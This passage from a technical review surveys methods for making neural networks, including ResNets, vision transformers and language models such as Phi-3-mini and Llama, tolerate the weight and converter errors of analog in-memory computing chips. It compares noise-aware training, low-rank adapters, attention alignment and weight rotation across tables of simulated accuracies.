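In simulations based on the PCM chip's measured errors, a ternary ResNet-32 lost less than half a point of accuracy, and a 4-bit version lost more than one point. This is consistent with the step sizes, since the same error is about 4% of a ternary step but 26% of a 4-bit step. Verhoef and colleagues' ternary CIFAR-100 network also lost little accuracy at a similar noise level. But the ternary ResNet-32 was less accurate than the 4-bit version both with and without the PCM errors. The network trained with noise and continuous weights did best, at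 93.7%.

In simulations with equal noise in training and testing, the CIFAR-10 network stayed within half a point of its baseline up to 5% noise, while a ResNet-34 on ImageNet lost more than half a point at 1.2%. Keeping the first and last layers free of noise raised the ResNet-34's accuracy by more than a point, although those layers hold less than 3% of its weights. With the measured phase-change memory (PCM) errors, which are smaller for small weights, the ResNet-34 reached 71.6%, about six points more than after ordinary or 4-bit training.

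Joshi and colleagues also tried training with noise added to the layer inputs, the sums or the images. After some tuning, each method gave similar accuracy on CIFAR-10, but networks trained with weight noise kept their accuracy better as the cells drifted.

### Eleven networks on the same simulated array

Rasch and colleagues simulated eleven networks on one type of PCM array, and included programming error, drift, output noise, voltage losses and limited converter precision. Together these effects cause an error of about 15% in each matrix multiplication, roughly the same as rounding the weights or inputs to four bits.

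The table gives the error rates for nine of the networks. The networks in the column "without retraining" use weights from ordinary training, but the researchers had already adjusted the digital scales and batch-normalization statistics to the array. The recovered share therefore measures the further improvement from training the weights with noise.

| Network | Task | Floating point | Without retraining, 1 hour | Trained with noise, 1 hour | Recovered share | Trained with noise, 1 year |
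|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 11.7% | 7.1% | 78% | 8.4% |
| WideResNet-16 | CIFAR-100 | 20.0% | 26.0% | 20.0% | nearly 100% | 21.3% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 30.5% | 47.9% | 32.2% | 90% | 35.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 23.9% | 32.5% | 24.8% | 89% | 27.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | 25.6% | 47.4% | 28.2% | 88% | 36.1% |
| WideResNet-50 | ImageNet | 21.5% | 40.1% | 23.8% | 88% | 27.9% |
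| LSTM | Speech recognition | 14.1% | 16.1% | 14.3% | 88% | 14.5% |
| RNN-T | Speech recognition | 11.8% | 28.2% | 12.4% | 97% | 13.3% |
| LSTM | Next-word prediction | 72.9% | 73.2% | 72.9% | 85% | 73.0% |

Most of these shares are close to the 82% and 88% that the ternary networks recovered under the strongest noise. The recovered share can't be calculated for the other two networks, the transformers BERT and ALBERT, because their results before and after training cover different sets of tasks. After training, BERT's error rate was 17.6%, compared with 17.5% in floating point, and ALBERT's was 20.5%, compared with 19.5%.

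To compare tasks of different difficulty, Rasch and colleagues divide each network's accuracy loss by the gap between its floating-point accuracy and random guessing. One hour after programming, BERT, WideResNet-16 and the three recurrent networks, which process speech or text one step at a time, had lost less than 1% of this gap. The large ImageNet classifiers lost the most, up to 3.6%. Removing the PCM noise from a few sensitive layers brought the loss below 1% in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, but in DenseNet-121 the layers that would need this contain more than half of the weights.

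The researchers raised the multiplication error to 20% by increasing one type of error at a time. Accuracy fell most when the extra error came from the inputs or outputs, for example from coarser converters, output noise or a nonlinear ADC, and much less when it came from the weights. This is probably because smaller inputs reduce the effect of weight errors, while output noise disturbs a small sum as much as a large one.

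If ternary networks react the same way, MAC noise may have caused more of their accuracy loss than its share of the error in the example layer implies.

### Language models with noise and 8-bit converters

Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, avoid the need for a language model's original training data by letting the model write its own training text. They used Phi-3-mini, which has more than three billion parameters, and the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. The procedure has four steps:

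1. Sample text from the original model, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.
2. Train a copy of the model to predict the same token probabilities as the original while noise disturbs the copy's weights. The Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 2% to 3% of the largest weight in each channel.
3. Round the inputs and outputs of each layer to 8 bits. Training adjusts the input ranges, which then stay fixed in use, because recalculating them for every token would be expensive in hardware.
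4. After each update, clip the largest weights so that the remaining ones make better use of the range of conductances.

Results improved with more training text, up to about 20 billion tokens, which is less than 1% of the amount used for the original models. At four bits, the training noise would be 14% to 21% of a quantization step.

Karfakis and Gupta list the published scores, averaged over four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. The noise in these simulations imitates the programming error of a PCM chip.

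| Version | Phi-3-mini | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no noise | 82.1% | 50.2% |
| Original, noisy weights | 76.5% | 38.5% |
| Trained with noise; noisy weights, 8-bit inputs and outputs | 79.7% | 45.5% |
| Trained for 4-bit weights (LLM-QAT); noisy weights, 8-bit inputs | 75.0% | 42.9% |
| Rounded to 4-bit weights after training (SpinQuant); noisy weights, 8-bit inputs | 30.1% | 25.0% |

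The original models in the second row have no converter errors, so the comparison is too favourable to them. When Karfakis and Gupta added 8-bit converters, Phi-3-mini scored 72.9% and Llama-3.2-1B scored 36.4%. With these scores as the baseline, training with noise recovers 74% of the drop in score for Phi-3-mini and 66% for Llama-3.2-1B.

Quantization-aware training was not a reliable substitute. It helped Llama-3.2-1B, but Phi-3-mini trained this way scored slightly lower than the original model when the weights were noisy. Büchel and colleagues, much like Joshi and colleagues, attribute this to the difference between fixed rounding errors and random noise. Rounding after training did poorly partly because the input ranges were fixed. When the ranges adapted to each token, the scores rose from 30.1% to 54.5% and from 25.0% to 35.1%.

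### Training a small digital adapter

*Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* describes a method that trains fewer parameters. The original weights stay in the analog array, and training changes only a small digital addition to each layer. This addition, a low-rank adapter, is the product of two narrow matrices. For a layer of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the layer itself. The adapters for LLaMA 3.1 8B contain 0.52% as many parameters as the model.

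The adapter can't cancel noise that changes with every forward pass, but it can shift the layer's outputs so that the noise matters less. The researchers trained the adapters at 6.7% noise and tested the model at several noise levels on HellaSwag, where it chooses the most plausible continuation of a text.

| Noise level | Four-bit steps, if relative to the largest weight | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|
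| 0 (original digital model) | 0 | 78.91% |
| 1% | 0.07 | 77.65% |
| 2% | 0.14 | 77.18% |
| 3% | 0.21 | 76.54% |
| 4% | 0.28 | 75.34% |
| 5% | 0.35 | 73.36% |
| 6% | 0.42 | 70.76% |
| 6.7% | 0.47 | 67.71% |

The paper calls the percentage a "relative amplitude" but does not specify what it is relative to. The conversion to steps assumes it is relative to the largest weight in a layer or channel, as in the studies whose method the paper follows. The choice matters because the LLaMA experiments did not clip the weights, so a single unusually large weight could raise the noise on all the weights that share its scale.

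Without adapters, the model scored 29.48% on HellaSwag at 6.7% noise, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The adapters recovered 77% of the lost accuracy, the largest share on any of the nine tests. They recovered 37% on the harder ARC science questions, 18% on WinoGrande (a test of common-sense reasoning) and 56% of the loss in the average score over all nine.

These figures leave out converter errors, but 6.7% may be too pessimistic for newly programmed PCM. With a detailed PCM model and no drift, the score was 76.21%, which corresponds to noise between 3% and 4%.

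Accuracy fell more abruptly when the model had to write out its reasoning. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train adapters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 3% noise. With these adapters, the model solved 83.55% of the problems at 2% noise and 70.74% at 3%. Without them, it solved 37.98% at 3%. Not all of this gain is protection against noise, because the same training raised the digital model's score from 67.63% to 85.06%.

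In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) use analog adapters whose cells can hold only a finite number of conductances, so a correction may be too small to write. They therefore collect small updates until their sum is large enough to program. They also reshape the inputs to reduce the errors from noisy, low-precision DACs, which improved training in simulations of two Llama models.

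### Noise that shifts a transformer's attention

A transformer's attention layers decide how much each word or image patch should draw on the others. Noise in the weights shifts these proportions. *ABNAT* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2027) simulated this effect in ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer with twelve blocks. The shift was small in the first eight blocks and rose sharply in the last four. Across noise settings, the average shift had a correlation of 0.96 with the loss of accuracy.

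A correlation this strong does not prove that the shifts cause the loss, because both could simply grow with the noise. Yao and colleagues tested the connection by adding a term to the training objective that penalizes differences in attention between the noisy network and a noise-free copy. The complete method, ABNAT, also uses the correct labels and the copy's output probabilities. The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100 with the same noise in training and testing.

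| Training | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.10 | σ = 0.15 | σ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 86.3% | 64.3% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| With noise | 85.0% | 79.2% | 71.5% | 58.9% |
| With noise and the copy's output probabilities | 87.2% | 82.7% | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| ABNAT | 87.6% | 84.0% | 78.7% | 70.1% |

At the highest noise level, aligning the attention raises accuracy almost eight points above what using the copy's output probabilities alone achieves. It also reduces the accuracy that networks trained for strong noise lose when they run without noise. Without noise, networks trained at σ = 0.20 reached 79.3% with ABNAT and 69.6% with ordinary noise training. Aligning all the blocks made training 83% slower than ordinary noise training. Aligning only the last four reduced the slowdown to 41% and lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points.

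The simulation stores each bit of an 8-bit weight separately and multiplies it by 1 plus a random number with standard deviation σ, so the noise level σ is not a share of the largest weight. It can't be converted to one exactly, because Yao and colleagues do not specify how they store negative weights. If seven bits hold the size and one the sign, the largest weight at σ = 0.20 has an error of about 15 eight-bit steps, which is 12% of its value and also 12% of a ternary step.

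The language-model results are much weaker. At σ = 0.20, aligning the attention lowered perplexity from 7,682 to 1,813 for Pythia-160M and from 2,330 to 941 for Pythia-2.8B. Even a perplexity of 941 is equivalent to guessing among 941 equally likely tokens, so neither model is usable at this noise level.

### Spreading out large weights instead of retraining

Karfakis and Gupta leave the network's function unchanged and alter only the numbers that the array processes. One method, centering, subtracts each input's average before the input reaches the array. If an input averages 5 and varies between 4 and 6, the array only has to process values between −1 and 1. The average always contributes the same amount to the sum, so software can calculate that contribution once and add it digitally. In typical layers of ResNet-50 and the language model Qwen3-1.7B, these averages account for between a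 quarter and a third of the inputs' total squared size.

The other method, rotation, mixes several weights so that none is much larger than the rest. Suppose four weights in a column are 8, 1, −1 and 0. The rotation forms four new weights, each half the sum of the old ones with one sign reversed:

(8 + 1 − 1 − 0) / 2 = 4
(8 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 2 = 5
(8 − 1 − 1 + 0) / 2 = 3
(−8 + 1 − 1 + 0) / 2 = −4

If the four inputs go through the same rotation, the sum of the products stays exactly the same, but the largest weight falls from 8 to 5. The highest conductance represents the largest weight, which therefore sets the scale for all the others. A cell error of 4% of the highest conductance thus falls from 0.32 to 0.20 in units of weight. The rotation does not change the sum of the squared inputs, so the error of the sum of the products also falls by 38%.

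A second rotation mixes the columns before the ADCs read them, and digital logic reverses it afterwards. This prevents a few large outputs from setting the ADC range shared by the whole array. Together, the two rotations reduced the ratio of the largest weight to the root mean square weight by a factor of 2.5 in the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and 2.9 in Qwen3-1.7B. The added digital work makes up less than 1% of the model's operations.

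In simulated resistive memory with 6-bit ADCs, one day after programming, these changes raised ViT-B/16's ImageNet accuracy from 37.4% to 82.9%, compared with 84.5% in floating point. They raised the average score of Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, on four multiple-choice tests from 27.0% to 72.2%, compared with 74.4% in floating point.

The method also comes close to published results for training with noise. The first four rows below are ImageNet accuracies, and the last two are average scores on multiple-choice tests.

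| Network | Simulated memory | Unmodified | Trained with noise | Centered and rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PCM | 56.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| ResNet-50 | PCM | 61.3% | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Resistive memory | 44.9% | 65.1% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Resistive memory | 58.1% | 72.4% | 72.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | PCM | 72.9% | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | PCM | 36.4% | 45.5% | 42.8% |

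The gains for ViT-B/16 and Phi-4 are large partly because their arrays have one weight scale and one ADC range for all 512 columns. In a comparison with arrays that adjust both for each column, centering and rotation added at most 7.1 points. They therefore help mainly by letting a simple array perform like one with separate settings for each column, whose extra circuits can take up as much area as the ADCs.

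Small language models still lose a lot after the changes. On PCM with 4-bit ADCs, Llama-3.2-1B reached 41.0%, compared with 50.1% in floating point, whereas Phi-4 reached 69.4%, compared with 74.4%. The language models also needed special treatment for the first token of each prompt. In one layer of Qwen3-1.7B, this token produced an input of 17,616, while the other tokens produced at most 9. Karfakis and Gupta process the first token digitally, because an input range wide enough for it would leave too few levels for the other tokens.

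Another way to avoid retraining is to keep the most sensitive parts of the model digital. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* applies this to models that send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Its method digitally runs the components that process every token, which typically hold 5% to 6% of the parameters, and the experts with the largest weight vectors. A proof for a simplified model shows that experts for common tokens develop larger weights and are therefore more sensitive to programming error.

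### Why transformers fail at lower noise

In Karfakis and Gupta's simulations, the unmodified ViT-B/16 lost about 40 points on PCM with 8-bit ADCs, even though the memory error seems small. They express this error as an effective precision, which after one day is 4.27 bits for PCM and 4.14 bits for resistive memory. These correspond to average errors of 3.0% and 3.3% of the largest weight, or 21% and 23% of a four-bit step. By comparison, the ternary networks lost almost nothing at 5% weight noise.

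Much of this difference probably comes from how large the typical weight is relative to the largest. If two thirds of a layer's ternary weights are nonzero, the typical (root mean square) weight is 82% of the largest, so an error of 5% of the largest weight is 6% of the typical one. In a transformer, most weights can be far smaller than the largest. If the typical weight were a tenth of the largest, an error of 3% of the largest would be 30% of the typical weight. Reducing the ratio of largest to typical weight by a factor of 2.5 to 2.9, as the rotations did, would lower this error to between 10% and 12%. Clipping also reduces the ratio. Joshi and colleagues clipped the weights of ResNet-32 at two standard deviations, so their 3.8% error was about 8% of the typical weight.

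A noise level in steps is therefore a poor basis for comparing networks whose weights are distributed differently across the grid. Ternary weights would also not necessarily have an error of 3% in the same memory. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* gives a formula, fitted to measurements from a 64-core PCM chip, in which the error grows with the weight. The error is 1.4% of the largest weight in the column for a weight of zero, 3.8% for a weight a fifth of the maximum and 12% for the maximum itself. Transformer weights are mostly small, but every nonzero ternary weight is at the maximum, so on such a chip it would have an error of 12% of a step, slightly above the third setting in *FQ-Conv*.

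Larger models of the same kind often tolerate noise better. After ten simulated years of PCM drift, MobileBERT (25 million parameters) lost about four points on question answering, BERT-Base (108 million) lost 0.63, and BERT-Large (334 million) lost 0.48. Larger language models also came closer to their floating-point scores in Karfakis and Gupta's simulations. This may be because larger models store information more redundantly. But size alone does not protect a network, since the unmodified Phi-4 still fell close to chance on resistive memory.

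### How far the chip measurements reach

Büchel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that tests of noise-trained networks on recent analog chips had covered only small convolutional and recurrent networks, with fewer than 50 million parameters. Karfakis and Gupta cite a 2025 demonstration of ALBERT, a transformer with about 12 million parameters, on an analog chip. Chen and colleagues included a much larger model, Llama-3.2-3B, in their flash-chip tests, but they rounded its weights after ordinary training. The results for noise-trained versions of Phi-3-mini, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Pythia all come from simulations.

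Some evidence supports using simulations at this scale. Joshi and colleagues' detailed PCM model, which includes drift and slowly changing noise, closely matched the measured accuracy of ResNet-32 over a day. However, that test covered only the stored weights of one small network, and Rasch and colleagues found that errors at the inputs and outputs are the most harmful.
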